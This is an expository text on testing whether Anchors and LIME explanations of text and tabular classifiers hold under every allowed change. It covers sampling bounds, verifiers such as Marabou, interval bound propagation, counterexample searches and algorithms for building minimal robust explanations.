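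Raising τ from 0.95 to 0.99 lowers the share of texts that may flip from 5% to 1%, but that 1% can still be an enormous number of texts. If an explanation leaves out 20 words and each has 16 options, including the original word, there are 16²⁰ possible texts, or about 1.2 × 10²⁴. If they are all equally likely, a rule with a precision of 0.99 may fail on 1% of them, which is about 10²² texts. A program that checked a million texts per second would need around 38 billion years to check them all. If UNK were the only alternative for each word, there would be just over a million texts, which the same program could check in about a second.

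A rule can pass with a small sample. If 59 random copies in a row keep their class, we can conclude with 95% confidence that the rule's precision is at least 0.95, because a rule with lower precision would produce such a run less than 5% of the time (0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.048).

More generally, if the true flip rate is p, the probability that N random copies contain no flip is (1 − p)ᴺ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives approximately 3/N, the highest flip rate consistent with the sample at 95% confidence. The table applies this limit to the 1.2 × 10²⁴ texts above.

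| Copies without a flip | Upper bound on the flip rate | Flipping texts this still allows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 3% | 3.6 × 10²² |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 3.6 × 10²⁰ |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% | 3.6 × 10¹⁸ |

The bound shrinks as N grows but never reaches zero. Even with τ set to 1, the sampling test would therefore not guarantee that there are no flips, because a sample without flips is still compatible with a small flip rate. Proving that there are none requires either checking every text in the perturbation set or analyzing the classifier's internal calculations in a way that covers every text.

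These figures don't mean that 10¹⁸ counterexamples exist, and the true number may be zero. If none of a million sampled copies flips the decision, that is good evidence that flips are rare under the recipe. But it doesn't show whether the classifier has no counterexamples, a few, or a great many that are still a tiny share of the total.

### How much Anchors promised

Anchors has never guaranteed that a prediction will stay the same under every change to the rest of the text. In *Nothing Else Matters*, despite the title, Ribeiro and colleagues qualify their claim with "(with high probability)". The 2018 paper puts "sufficient" in quotation marks in its abstract and warns that every method of this kind depends on a perturbation distribution varied enough to reveal the model's behaviour.

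The weaker guarantee suits the purpose of Anchors, which is to let users predict what a classifier will do with new inputs and know when they cannot. If a flip occurs once in a million ordinary texts, a user who relies on the anchor will almost never be wrong. Ruling out every exception could make the explanation much longer just to cover texts that nobody will write.

This defence works only if the recipe's copies resemble the texts the user will see, and copies filled with UNK do not. A reviewer could easily write "the storyline is thin but the acting is superb", but that sentence has a probability of zero under the default recipe, which instead produces strings no reviewer would write. The similarity recipe's copies are closer to real texts, but its probabilities reflect distances in an embedding and settings such as the number of neighbours, not how often people use each word.

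Some descriptions of the method also omit the qualification. Seldon's guide to Anchors says the sentiment is negative as long as *not good* is present, "regardless of the other words in the movie review". The formal condition, with its threshold and confidence level, appears further down the same page.

A low flip rate also gives little protection against someone who chooses the replacement deliberately. In the recipe with 20 neighbours, *storyline* appears in one copy out of 40, which is rare enough for the anchor to pass. A program that keeps *superb* in place and tries the neighbours of *plot* one at a time will find *storyline* in at most 20 attempts.

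## How a decision-flipping change to the left-out words is found

Trying every replacement is practical when only *plot* can change, but not when many left-out words can change at once. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) allowed each word of a film review to change to one of a few similar words, which gave the median IMDB review 10³¹ possible versions. A program can instead search the most promising versions for one that flips the decision, or try to prove that no version does.

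### The robustness query

La Malfa and colleagues write the test as a formula. Let x be the embedded text, meaning the embeddings of its words in order, and let M(x) be the class that the classifier returns. For each word w, B(w) is the set of points in the embedding space that may take its place. Given a text t and a set of named words E, B_E(t) contains every x′ that keeps the original embedding of each word in E and uses any point from B(w) for each left-out word w. E is a robust explanation if

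M(x′) = M(x) for every x′ in B_E(t)

If the classifier assigns even one text x′ to a different class, the explanation is not robust, however rare that text is. The left-out words vary independently, so the test includes texts in which all of them change at once. La Malfa and colleagues prove that a robust explanation has a precision of 1 under any perturbation distribution that draws only from the same set of texts.

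Research on certified robustness usually studies the case where E is empty, so any word may change. The same methods work for explanations, because the only added requirement is to hold the embeddings of the words the explanation names fixed.

### Four kinds of allowed change

The result of the test depends on the choice of B(w).

| Allowed change | What may replace the word |
| --- | --- |
| Ball of radius ε | any point within a distance ε of the word's embedding |
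| Box around the k nearest words | any point in the smallest box, with sides parallel to the axes, that contains those words' embeddings |
| List of substitutes | only the words on the list |
| Any value | any point in the embedding space |

The ball comes from image recognition, where the numbers are pixel intensities and every point is a valid image. A ball is harder to interpret for text, because the same ε may include many neighbours of one word and none of another. La Malfa and colleagues mostly used boxes, because they found that k was easier to choose than ε and that the proofs ran faster. Building a box requires only the lowest and highest value of each embedding number among the k words.

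Choosing substitutes from a list limits the search to actual words, excluding the points between them in the embedding space. Jia and colleagues listed up to eight neighbours of each word from a counter-fitted embedding, a type that Mrkšić and colleagues adjusted to move opposites apart. They removed substitutes that a language model rated as making the sentence much less probable. They also allowed only one replacement per position, because repeated replacements drift away from the original meaning. When they linked neighbours of neighbours into groups, 19,122 of the 50,000 vocabulary words ended up in one group, which included *good*, *bad*, *excellent* and *terrible*.

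The strictest test lets the left-out words take any value. Abductive explanations must pass this test, since they are minimal sets of features that imply the decision whatever the other features are. For text, often only the whole text passes. Even with balls of radius 0.1, La Malfa and colleagues found that the smallest robust explanation of "the gorgeously elaborate continuation of the lord of the rings" included every word.

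The strict test is easier to pass when only one word changes. La Malfa, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Robustness of Text Classification through Maximal Safe Radius Computation*, proved for some texts that no single-word replacement, sensible or not, would change the class.

### Searching for a counterexample

A program with access to the network's internals can use gradients, which measure how fast the output changes as each embedding number changes. The program shifts the embeddings of the left-out words in the direction that makes the current class less likely, and repeats this until the decision flips or it reaches a step limit.

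Hsieh, Yeh and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluations and Methods for Explanation through Robustness Analysis*, use this kind of search to score explanations of images and text. They hold the named features fixed by undoing any change to them after each step. Their score is the size of the smallest change to the left-out features that flips the decision, so a higher score means a better explanation. The search gives only an upper limit on this score, because finding a flip at a distance of 0.3 doesn't rule out another at 0.1.

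Gradient searches usually end at a point that corresponds to no word. Other searches try actual words. La Malfa, Wu and colleagues begin with single replacements and then build combinations, prioritizing those that most reduce the classifier's confidence. They filter out words whose part of speech doesn't fit. Jia and colleagues use a genetic algorithm, which keeps 60 altered reviews and changes and combines them over 40 rounds.

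Running the classifier once on a counterexample is enough to check it, but a failed search doesn't prove that no counterexample exists. In *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*, Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019) measured how misleading a failed search can be. They trained a sentiment classifier to resist HotFlip, a gradient-based attack, and let the attack make up to three typing errors in each text. The classifier was still right on 74.9% of the texts, but when they tried every allowed combination of errors, it stayed right on only 25.8%.

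The gap was much smaller for synonyms (76.8% against 74.6%). Swapping in up to three synonyms produced at most 5,136 versions of a text, while the typing errors produced up to 1.4 million. Even so, HotFlip missed some simple flips. In a positive review of a romp "that hollywood too rarely provides", changing *provides* to *gives* made the prediction negative.

### Proving that no counterexample exists

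For the invented classifier, which adds up word scores, a proof takes one line of arithmetic. With *superb* as the explanation, we take the lowest score that each position in the review can have:

| Word | Possible scores | Lowest |
| --- | --- | --- |
| superb (named) | +3 | +3 |
| plot | 0, or −2.5 as *storyline* | −2.5 |
| thin | −1, or −4 as *dreadful* | −4 |
| all others | 0 | 0 |

The lowest possible sum is 3 − 2.5 − 4 = −3.5, so a counterexample exists. The words that give this sum form the counterexample "the storyline is dreadful but the acting is superb". If *storyline* scored −0.5 and *dreadful* −2, the lowest sum would be +0.5, which would prove that all four texts containing *superb* are positive without classifying any of them. For 20 left-out words with 16 options each, the method looks up 320 scores instead of checking about 10²⁴ texts.

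Interval bound propagation extends this idea to neural networks. It starts with the range of each embedding number inside the boxes, computes the range of every value in the next layer, and repeats this for each layer until it reaches the output. If the original class's lowest possible score is higher than the highest possible score of every other class, no counterexample exists.

The ranges can be wider than the values the network produces. Suppose two parts of a network take the same left-out word as input and compute the same number v, which lies between −2 and 2. If the output is 3 + v − v, it is always 3. But interval bounds treat the two copies of v as unrelated and give a lowest output of 3 − 2 − 2 = −1. Because this bound is negative, the proof fails, even though no change to the word can flip the decision.

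Jia and colleagues measured the effect of word substitutions on 1,000 IMDB reviews. The table shows how many reviews a convolutional network classified correctly after their genetic search, and how many it provably classifies correctly under every allowed substitution. The number it actually classifies correctly under every allowed substitution lies between these two.

| Training | Correct after search | Proved correct |
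| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | 7.9% | 0.1% |
| With randomly altered reviews added | 35.2% | 0.3% |
| To make the interval bounds tight | 75.0% | 74.2% |

For the network in the second row, neither method settles about 35% of the reviews. Training for tight bounds leaves almost no reviews unsettled, but it lowered accuracy on unaltered reviews from 89% to 81%. It also produces a different classifier, so it doesn't help someone who wants to explain an existing one's decisions. For the network in the last row, the proofs took five seconds for all 1,000 reviews, while the search took over three hours.

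Verifiers such as Marabou can avoid the uncertainty by splitting the problem into cases. Many networks are built from ReLU units, which output zero for a negative input and pass a positive one through unchanged. Once we fix which units output zero, the rest of the calculation is linear, and a solver can determine whether any input in the allowed set leads to another class. Each undecided unit can double the number of cases, so Marabou first computes bounds to settle as many units as possible.

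Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Verification*, call a verifier complete if it always settles the question and incomplete if it may return "unknown". La Malfa and colleagues used the verifiers Marabou and Neurify, which both returned either a proof or a counterexample. Marabou was fast on fully connected networks but needed a lot of memory for convolutional ones, for which Neurify was more efficient.

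Neither approach scales well to larger networks. The exact calculation is NP-hard, so the time it takes can grow exponentially with the size of the network. Interval bounds are still quick to compute, but they become too loose. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) reports no usable result from them on the language model BERT, because the intervals grow exponentially with the number of layers.

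Longer embeddings also make proofs harder. La Malfa, Wu and colleagues computed how far a single word's embedding could provably move without flipping the decision. The distance averaged 28% of the width of the embedding space with five numbers per word, and 0.2% with 100.

### Counterexamples that are not text

The main objection to this test is that a counterexample may not be a text that anyone could write. Balls and boxes contain infinitely many points, and only a few of them are embeddings of words. Casadio and colleagues use the term "embedding gap" for the mismatch between regions of the embedding space and the sentences they are supposed to represent.

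In a variant of the film review, the decision can flip at an embedding that belongs to no word. Suppose *superb* and *thin* stay fixed and together contribute +2, and *plot* can be replaced only by *script* or *tale*. *Plot*, *script* and *tale* each have an embedding of two numbers, which the classifier subtracts from the sum.

| Replacement | Embedding | Sum | Answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
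| plot (original) | (0, 0) | +2 | positive |
| script | (1.5, 0) | +0.5 | positive |
| tale | (0, 1.5) | +0.5 | positive |
| no word | (1.5, 1.5) | −1 | negative |

The smallest box around the three words includes the point (1.5, 1.5), so a verifier will correctly report a counterexample in the box. But neither of the allowed words flips the decision.

Boxes are still useful because they make proofs tractable, and a proof for a box covers every word inside it and every combination of those words across the text. As Huang and colleagues note, any text that passes the test on a larger set must also pass it on the smaller set of real substitutions. A text that passes on the smaller set can still fail on the larger one. La Malfa and Kwiatkowska (2021), in *The King is Naked*, point out that one small region of points that are not words can prevent a proof for a much larger region of harmless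 replacements.

A failure on the box therefore does not show whether any real replacement flips the decision. To check, the program substitutes the actual neighbours and runs the classifier on the resulting texts. If one of them gets a different class, the explanation fails for real words too. If the program can try every combination and none flips the decision, the explanation holds for those words. With many left-out words, there may be too many combinations to try, so a flip cannot be ruled out. La Malfa and colleagues measured the failure rates of Anchors on boxes, so some of those failures may not occur with any real text.

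A tighter shape reduces the problem. In the example, the triangle with the three words at its corners excludes (1.5, 1.5), and the lowest sum in it is +0.5, which proves the decision safe. Computing such shapes exactly is infeasible when embeddings have many numbers. Huang and colleagues instead draw a shape around all the texts that have one substitution and stretch it to cover texts with several substitutions. Casadio and colleagues embed whole sentences, draw a box around paraphrases of a sentence and rotate it to fit more closely. They found that regions built from paraphrases were easier to verify than plain balls and contained more unseen sentences of the right kind.

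Even if the test uses only real words, a word's near neighbours may still include its opposites. Counter-fitted embeddings make this less likely, and Huang and colleagues found that they also let interval bounds verify up to 33.2% more texts. But counter-fitting needs large dictionaries of synonyms and opposites, which *Beyond Cosine Similarity* (2026) describes as a serious bottleneck for languages such as Turkish.

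Even suitable synonyms can combine into a sentence unlike any in the classifier's training data. *Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness* (2023) raises this objection to tests that evaluate explanations by altering the input, including those that try to make natural changes.

### The same class or the right class

The query tests whether the class stays the same, but sometimes it should change. Casadio and colleagues asked a language model to rephrase a message in which a user asks whether they are chatting with a human. One result was "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which is a different question. If the region contains this sentence, proving that the class never changes there also proves that the classifier gets the sentence wrong.

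La Malfa and Kwiatkowska argue that word replacement is too narrow a test of whether a classifier handles language well. A classifier that makes the same prediction for "the movie was good" and "the film was nice" may still fail on "an enjoyable thriller", which no word-for-word replacement produces. They propose generating texts with linguistic rules, such as negating a sentence, and comparing the classifier's prediction for each text with the correct label.

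In tests, training with interval bounds generally did not help with such rules. On template-built reviews of mixed sentiment, the accuracy of fully connected networks fell from 47% to 29%. Convolutional networks improved on negated reviews, but only from 38% to 50%, which is no better than guessing between two classes.

Their definition is a better standard for a classifier than for an explanation, because a robust explanation must hold for every generated text. The definition only requires the average accuracy on those texts to stay within a chosen margin of the usual accuracy, so a classifier can meet it and still get some of them wrong.

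## How often explanations fail the test

La Malfa and colleagues ran Anchors on four small sentiment classifiers and used a verifier to search for a counterexample to each anchor among nearby replacements of the left-out words. The share of anchors that were robust ranged from 0% to 12.5% across the classifiers. Yet the anchors' average precision was at least 0.97 for every classifier, above the usual threshold of 0.95.

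### Anchors for film reviews and tweets

The texts came from SST, the collection of film-review snippets, and from a collection of tweets. For each collection, La Malfa and colleagues trained fully connected networks, in which every unit of one layer feeds every unit of the next, and convolutional networks, which apply the same small calculation to each stretch of neighbouring words.

Anchors estimated precision on altered copies of the text, in which it replaced words with ones that a language model proposed to fit the context instead of with UNK. The verifier tested robustness by keeping the anchor's words fixed and letting the embedding of every other word take any point in the box around its k nearest words.

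| Network | Texts | Accuracy | k | Average precision | Robust anchors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fully connected | SST | 89% | 15 | 0.996 | 12.5% |
| Fully connected | Twitter | 82% | 15 | 0.975 | 7.5% |
| Convolutional | SST | 89% | 25 | 0.995 | 0% |
| Convolutional | Twitter | 77% | 25 | 0.971 | 5.4% |

An average precision of 0.996 means that about four copies in a thousand flip, which is compatible with seven anchors in eight having a counterexample. Random changes rarely produce the particular combination of words that flips the decision, but the verifier searches for it. La Malfa and colleagues still had reason to expect fewer counterexamples. The language model can propose words far outside the boxes, so the anchors had already been tested against random changes more drastic than the verifier's and had rarely failed.

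Precision is also a poor predictor of how many of a network's anchors are robust. The convolutional network for SST has the second-highest precision in the table but no robust anchors, while the one for Twitter has the lowest precision and a few robust anchors.

These percentages are based on only 40 texts per collection. Five anchors out of 40 is 12.5%, three is 7.5%, and 5.4% matches two out of 37. If La Malfa and colleagues had drawn the texts at random, five out of 40 would be compatible with a true rate from about 4% to 27%, and none out of 40 with a rate of up to about 9%. Those ranges would be too wide to rank the four networks, but they would leave little doubt that most anchors fail.

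They chose the texts deliberately, though, rather than at random. They balanced positive and negative texts and included both very strongly worded ones and hard cases such as double negations and mixed opinions. One failed anchor was for a correct decision about "This one is not nearly as dreadful as expected". Decisions are probably easier to flip on hard texts and harder to flip on strongly worded ones, so the failure rate on ordinary texts could be higher or lower.

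The tests also differed between the two types of network. The box around a word's 25 nearest neighbours contains the box around its 15 nearest, so an anchor that is robust at k = 25 is also robust at k = 15, but one that is robust at k = 15 may not be robust at k = 25. The convolutional networks may have done worse partly because their left-out words could vary over larger boxes.

The boxes also contain points that belong to no word, so the share of anchors that fail against the k actual neighbours may be lower than the share in the table, but not higher.

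The networks were tiny by current standards. They had at most about 20,000 parameters and represented each word with five numbers, whereas the smaller version of the language model BERT has about 110 million parameters. The experiment does not show whether anchors for a model like BERT fail more or less often. It also did not include LIME, so it gives no robustness rate for LIME on text.

It is harder to tell how much of the failure is due to Anchors and how much to the classifiers. If small changes almost anywhere in a text can flip a network's decision, no short list of words is robust, however well a method chooses it. Jia and colleagues' results on film reviews show that ordinary training can produce such networks. A fair test of Anchors would compare each anchor with the most robust list of the same length.

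### How far the words have to move

A pass-or-fail result at a single k also does not show how much change an explanation can withstand. In the film review, suppose that *storyline* is the third-nearest neighbour of *plot* and *dreadful* the twelfth-nearest neighbour of *thin*, and that every other neighbour scores the same as the word it replaces. If each left-out word can change only to one of its two nearest neighbours, *superb* is a robust explanation. With three neighbours, the explanation fails because *storyline* can replace *plot*.

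Suppose the second classifier from the discussion of LIME, which gives *storyline* a score of 0, has the same neighbours. The explanation then holds up to eleven neighbours and fails at the twelfth, when *dreadful* becomes available. Both explanations fail a test at k = 15, although the second holds for many more neighbours than the first.

A graded test measures how large a change makes an explanation fail. Hsieh and colleagues, for example, score an explanation by the size of the smallest change their search finds that flips the classifier's decision. This score can distinguish an explanation that fails after a slight change from one that fails only after a drastic one.

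The score is only useful for comparing explanations of the same length. Adding a word to an explanation leaves one fewer word to change, so the smallest change that flips the decision cannot get smaller. A longer explanation therefore never scores worse than a shorter one it contains. The score also has no natural pass mark, because the same distance in an embedding means different things for different words.

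### A pit viper and a toad

More evidence exists for tabular data, in which each input is a row of features, such as a person's age and occupation. In *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations*, Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2019) tested LIME and Anchors on boosted trees, which are classifiers that add up scores from many small decision trees. Their test is stricter than the one for text in one respect, because the left-out features can take any value, not just a nearby one.

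They illustrate it with a dataset of animals and a very simple model that has one tree for each of seven classes. Each tree looks at a single feature and gives its class one of two scores, and the class with the highest score wins.

The model classifies a pit viper as a reptile. Anchors explains this by the snake's lack of hair, milk, teeth and fins. (The record in the example lists the snake as toothless.) But the dataset also contains a toad that lacks all four, and the model classifies it as an amphibian.

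| | Pit viper | Toad |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Amphibian score, from the tail | −0.0547 (has one) | +0.0079 (has none) |
| Reptile score, from venom | +0.0290 (venomous) | −0.0445 (not venomous) |
| Best score of the other five classes | −0.0537 | −0.0537 |
| Answer | reptile | amphibian |

The two animals differ only in tail and venom, but the explanation includes neither. It includes hair and teeth, which the model never uses.

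Neither of these changes flips the decision on its own. Without its tail, the snake scores 0.0290 as a reptile and 0.0079 as an amphibian, so the model still classifies it as a reptile. With its tail but no venom, it scores −0.0445 as a reptile, which is still the highest of the seven scores. Changing some other left-out features can flip the decision alone. If the snake had feathers, for example, it would score 0.2853 as a bird, and the model would classify it as one.

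### Boosted trees on five datasets

Ignatiev and colleagues then trained larger models, with 50 trees per class, on five datasets about people. *Adult* is about whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year, *lending* about whether a loan will turn bad, and *german* about credit risk. *Recidivism* and *compas* are about whether someone will reoffend.

They wrote each model as a set of logical constraints and gave it to a solver, a program that either finds an input satisfying all the constraints or proves that none exists. The solver searched for an input that kept the named features but was classified differently. They did this for every distinct row of each dataset, so the sample was far larger than the one for text.

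The table shows how often the solver found such an input. It also compares the average number of features in an anchor with the average number in the smallest explanations that guarantee the decision.

| Dataset | Rows | LIME contradicted | Anchors contradicted | Features in an anchor | Features needed for a guarantee |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| adult | 5,579 | 61.3% | 80.5% | 2.8 | 3.9 |
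| lending | 4,414 | 24.0% | 3.0% | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| recidivism | 3,696 | 94.1% | 99.4% | 3.3 | 5.5 |
| compas | 778 | 71.9% | 84.4% | 2.2 | 3.6 |
| german | 1,000 | 85.3% | 99.7% | 2.2 | 6.3 |

The failure rate of Anchors rises with the gap between the last two columns. The gap is 0.1 features for *lending*, where 3% of the anchors fail, and 4.1 features for *german*, where nearly all of them do. This is partly because an explanation with two features must have a counterexample if the decision needs at least six for a guarantee. The *lending* model seems to be an exception because its decisions usually depend on one or two features, so a short explanation can name them all.

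LIME can fail even when another list of the same length would guarantee the decision. The user must choose how many features LIME shows, and Ignatiev and colleagues set this number, for each row, to the size of an explanation that does guarantee the decision. On the *recidivism* data, LIME still chose a list with a counterexample for 94.1% of the rows. It picks the features with the largest average contributions, which need not be the ones that together guarantee the decision.

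LIME has a lower failure rate than Anchors on four of the five datasets, but the comparison is unfair because LIME was given a suitable number of features to name, while Anchors had to determine the number. LIME also produced more explanations that guaranteed the decision but included a feature they didn't need. On *compas*, these made up 20.6% of its explanations, compared with 1.7% for Anchors.

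The developers of LIME, like those of Anchors, never promised that the features in an explanation guarantee the classifier's decision. Marques-Silva (2023), in *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods*, defends testing Anchors for such a guarantee by quoting the original description, which says that changes to the other features "do not matter". He concludes that nobody should use such explainers where mistakes could be catastrophic. That conclusion depends on how common exceptions are, since the formal definition of an anchor allows them.

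### How many inputs disagree

The solver's test counts an anchor as contradicted whether it is wrong for half of all inputs or for one in a billion, so the 99.7% for *german* doesn't measure how often each anchor is wrong.

A model-counting program can measure how often an explanation holds. Such a program computes how many inputs satisfy a logical formula, often without listing them. It can count the inputs that keep the features named in the explanation unchanged, then count how many of those also keep the class. Dividing the second count by the first gives the explanation's exact precision, if every combination of values is equally likely.

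*Provably Precise, Succinct and Efficient Explanations for Decision Trees* (Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues, 2022) gives an example of a decision tree with three features and 32 possible inputs. If the explanation names only the third feature, 16 inputs share its value and 15 of them receive the same class, so the precision is 15/16, or about 0.94. If the explanation names the first and third features, four inputs match and all receive the same class, so the precision is 1.

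Izza and colleagues can do this count quickly for a single tree by multiplying the number of allowed values along each path. They compared their method with Anchors on decision trees and concluded that explainers that ignore the model's internals give poor guarantees of precision.

Narodytska and colleagues (2019) applied model counting to anchors for binarised neural networks. La Malfa and colleagues describe the method as translating both the network and the explanation into a logical formula. Marques-Silva summarises the result as a significant chance that the prediction will differ when the anchor applies, but gives no figure.

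Plain counting gives an absurd combination of values the same weight as a common one. Wang, Khosravi and Van den Broeck (2021), in *Probabilistic Sufficient Explanations*, instead learned from the data how likely each combination is. They kept the features named in the explanation fixed, drew the rest from this distribution and recorded how often the class stayed the same. Their measure has the same form as an anchor's precision, but uses realistic inputs instead of the altered copies that Anchors makes.

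The first test used images of handwritten digits and boosted trees that distinguish threes from fives. Each explanation was a set of pixels. Anchors generated the explanations with a threshold of 0.95, and 10,000 samples were then drawn for each one.

| Explanations of 50 digit images | Average share of samples with the same class |
| --- | --- |
| Anchors | 0.66 |
| Wang and colleagues' method, same number of pixels | 0.86 |
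| Wang and colleagues' method, 10 pixels | 0.99 |

With two classes, a share of 0.66 is closer to the 0.5 expected from guessing than to the 0.95 a user would expect. These anchors fail even the weaker standard of usually being enough. The number of pixels is not the only problem, since better sets of the same size existed.

On the *adult* data, by contrast, anchors kept the class in 98% of realistic inputs, though they named only two of the 11 features on average. Wang and colleagues attribute overconfident results in general to the difference between an explainer's altered copies and the data. That difference may be much larger for images, because changing scattered pixels of a digit rarely produces another realistic digit, while changing a few entries in a person's record often produces another plausible record.

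Ignatiev and colleagues found that 80.5% of the anchors for *adult* have at least one counterexample. That figure and the 98% could both be true even for a single classifier, because an anchor with a few rare exceptions fails the solver's test but still predicts nearly every realistic decision correctly. The two studies also used different classifiers and slightly different sets of features.

### Inputs that cannot occur

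The solver can produce impossible inputs, such as a husband who has never married. If only such inputs contradict an explanation, the failure hardly matters. Marques-Silva acknowledges this as a possible criticism of the rates for boosted trees.

Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues (2022), in *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True*, repeated the test with impossible inputs excluded. They extracted rules from each dataset, such as "if someone is a husband, he is married", and kept only those that held in every row of the data used for learning. If φ stands for all the rules together, an explanation E passes when

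M(x′) = M(x) for every x′ that keeps the features in E and satisfies φ

This is the robustness query with one extra condition, so an explanation that passed without the rules also passes with them.

They give an example with three steps for predicting income:

1. If the person is married, predict a high income.
2. Otherwise, if the person is male and not a husband, predict a low income.
3. Otherwise, predict a high income.

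The second step gives a low prediction for a separated man whose family role is "not in family". Suppose the explanation names only his sex and family role. Changing his marital status to "married" triggers the first step and flips the prediction, so the explanation fails. But the only man with that role in the example's data is separated, which gives the rule that every man with that role is separated. When the test applies this rule, it excludes the married man, and the explanation passes.

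Yu and colleagues ran the full test on 62 datasets, made from 24 public ones by dividing numerical features into intervals in different ways. They explained decisions of boosted trees, binarised neural networks and decision lists, which are sequences of steps like the one above. The table shows the average share of explanations without a counterexample.

| Explainer and model | All inputs allowed | Rule-breaking inputs excluded |
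| --- | --- | --- |
| LIME, decision lists | 6.1% | 31.1% |
| LIME, boosted trees | 38.3% | 60.6% |
| LIME, binarised networks | 8.2% | 47.9% |
| Anchors, decision lists | 24.0% | 73.9% |
| Anchors, boosted trees | 13.9% | 73.0% |
| Anchors, binarised networks | 6.6% | 70.1% |

The objection is therefore largely right about Anchors. When counterexamples that break a rule are excluded, the failure rate for boosted trees falls from about 86% to 27%, so most of the failing anchors had only counterexamples of that kind. But for every type of model, more than a quarter of the anchors still fail, and LIME's explanations fail more often.

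The figures for LIME are not comparable with those from 2019 because Yu and colleagues did not limit the number of features and counted every feature whose weight supported the decision. SHAP, treated the same way, passed in 92% to 95% of cases once they applied the rules. But long lists of features pass more easily, and most of the passing explanations from all three explainers contained unnecessary features.

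The rules may exclude too much. In the example, the rule about men outside a family rests on a single row, and a married man who lives apart from his wife would break it. When Yu and colleagues checked their rules on held-out rows, the average rule was right about 99% of the time. But they extracted around 2,000 rules per dataset, and an input counts as impossible if it breaks any one of them, so some of the excluded counterexamples probably describe people who could exist.

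But rules learned from a limited dataset can't catch every impossible combination, so some of the remaining failures may be spurious too. The share of anchors that a realistic input contradicts may therefore be higher or lower than the failure rate with the rules applied. It can't exceed the failure rate with all inputs allowed, because that test includes every realistic input.

Much of the tabular evidence also comes from one group of researchers. Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva co-wrote the tests on boosted trees, the rule-based test and the work on decision trees, and they develop logical explainers that compete with LIME and Anchors. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the model on it, so their involvement is little reason to doubt the individual failures, but it matters more for how failure is defined. Wang and colleagues, outside the group, used a more lenient standard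 and found very good anchors on one dataset and very poor ones on another.

La Malfa and colleagues' test on text has no filter like these rules. Their boxes keep each replacement close to the original word, but don't ensure that the words of the altered text fit together. A few thousand rules about pairs or triples of words would not capture the grammar and meaning that determine which texts are possible. A language model could filter out some impossible texts by rejecting improbable sentences. This might remove many of the verifier's counterexamples, but the filter should accept a plausible sentence such as "the storyline is thin but the acting is superb".

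## Explanations that hold under every allowed change

A verifier that finds counterexamples can also help build an explanation that has no counterexamples. In the review "the plot is thin but the acting is superb", replacing *superb*, *thin* or *plot* alone flips the decision, so a robust explanation must include all three words. No other word has an allowed replacement, so these three words are the smallest robust explanation, whereas Anchors gave only *superb*.

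A robust explanation can also reflect a difference that LIME misses. LIME gives the same weights for a second classifier that scores *storyline* at 0 instead of −2.5. For that classifier, the smallest robust explanation is just *superb* and *thin*, because replacing *plot* no longer changes anything.

### Any change or a bounded change

Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2018), in *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models*, treat explaining a decision as abduction, the search for hypotheses that account for an observation. The observation is the classifier's decision, and the hypotheses are the values of the input's features. An abductive explanation is a set E of features that meets two conditions:

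- M(x′) = M(x) for every input x′ that has the same values as x on the features in E.
- Removing any feature from E breaks the first condition.

To check the first condition, a solver needs the classifier itself, written out as constraints, and not only its answers.

For text, the first condition is usually too strict. If any word of the review could become any other word, *dreadful*, which scores −4, could replace the first *the* and lower the sum from +2 to −2. Replacing any of the nine words with *dreadful* would flip the decision, so the only abductive explanation is the whole review.

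La Malfa and colleagues therefore limit the left-out words to a perturbation set. They also give each word a cost C(w) and look for the cheapest explanation that passes the test. Their optimal robust explanation is the set E that minimises

Σ C(w), summed over the words w in E, subject to E being robust

If every word has the same penalty, a robust explanation with the lowest total penalty is also one with the fewest words. Users can give a higher penalty to words they would rather not see in the explanation.

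### Dropping words one at a time

The simplest way to build a guaranteed explanation is to start with every word in it and try dropping each one in turn. A word stays out if the verifier proves that no counterexample exists with the word left out, and goes back in if the verifier finds one. Each word needs only one check, because leaving out more words later can only make a flip easier. The film review takes nine checks, and the three words with harmful replacements remain.

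The result can depend on the order of the checks. In a variant of the review, the sum starts at +2 and *superb* has no replacement. The only replacement for *thin* lowers the sum by 1.5, and those for *plot* and *acting* lower it by 0.6 each. No single replacement flips the decision, and neither does replacing both *plot* and *acting*, which leaves the sum at +0.8. But replacing *thin* and either *plot* or *acting* makes the sum negative.

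If the algorithm drops *thin* first, it must then keep both *plot* and *acting*, but if it tries *plot* first, it ends with *thin* alone. Both explanations guarantee the decision and neither contains a spare word, but one is twice as long as the other. The gap can be much wider. Blanc, Lange and Tan (2021) point out in *Provably efficient, succinct, and precise explanations* that a decision can have one guaranteed explanation with a single feature and another, also without a spare feature, that names all the features but one.

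A guaranteed explanation can also leave out a feature that matters a lot to the model. Ignatiev and colleagues explain that a small model classified a pit viper as a reptile because it has a backbone and a tail but no feathers, milk, fins or legs. This explanation omits venom, the only feature that affects the model's reptile score. As long as the six named features stay fixed, reptile still scores highest even if the animal has no venom. Replacing the tail with venom in the list would also guarantee the decision, so whether the reader learns about venom depends on which explanation the program happens to return.

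### Working from counterexamples

A second algorithm finds the smallest explanation by collecting counterexamples. A robust explanation must include at least one of the words that each counterexample changes, or that counterexample would refute it. A set of words that meets this requirement for all the counterexamples found so far is called a hitting set. In each round, the algorithm computes the smallest hitting set and passes it to the verifier.

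For the variant of the review, the search could go as follows:

| Round | Proposed explanation | Words changed in the counterexample |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | no words | plot, thin, acting |
| 2 | plot | thin, acting |
| 3 | thin | no counterexample exists |

The first proposal that passes is the smallest robust explanation, because any smaller set would miss one of the known counterexamples.

Counterexamples that change few words are the most useful. One that changes a single word shows that the explanation must include that word, while one that changes 20 shows only that it must include at least one of them. La Malfa and colleagues found that the basic algorithm often failed to finish, so they added a search for counterexamples that change as few words as possible.

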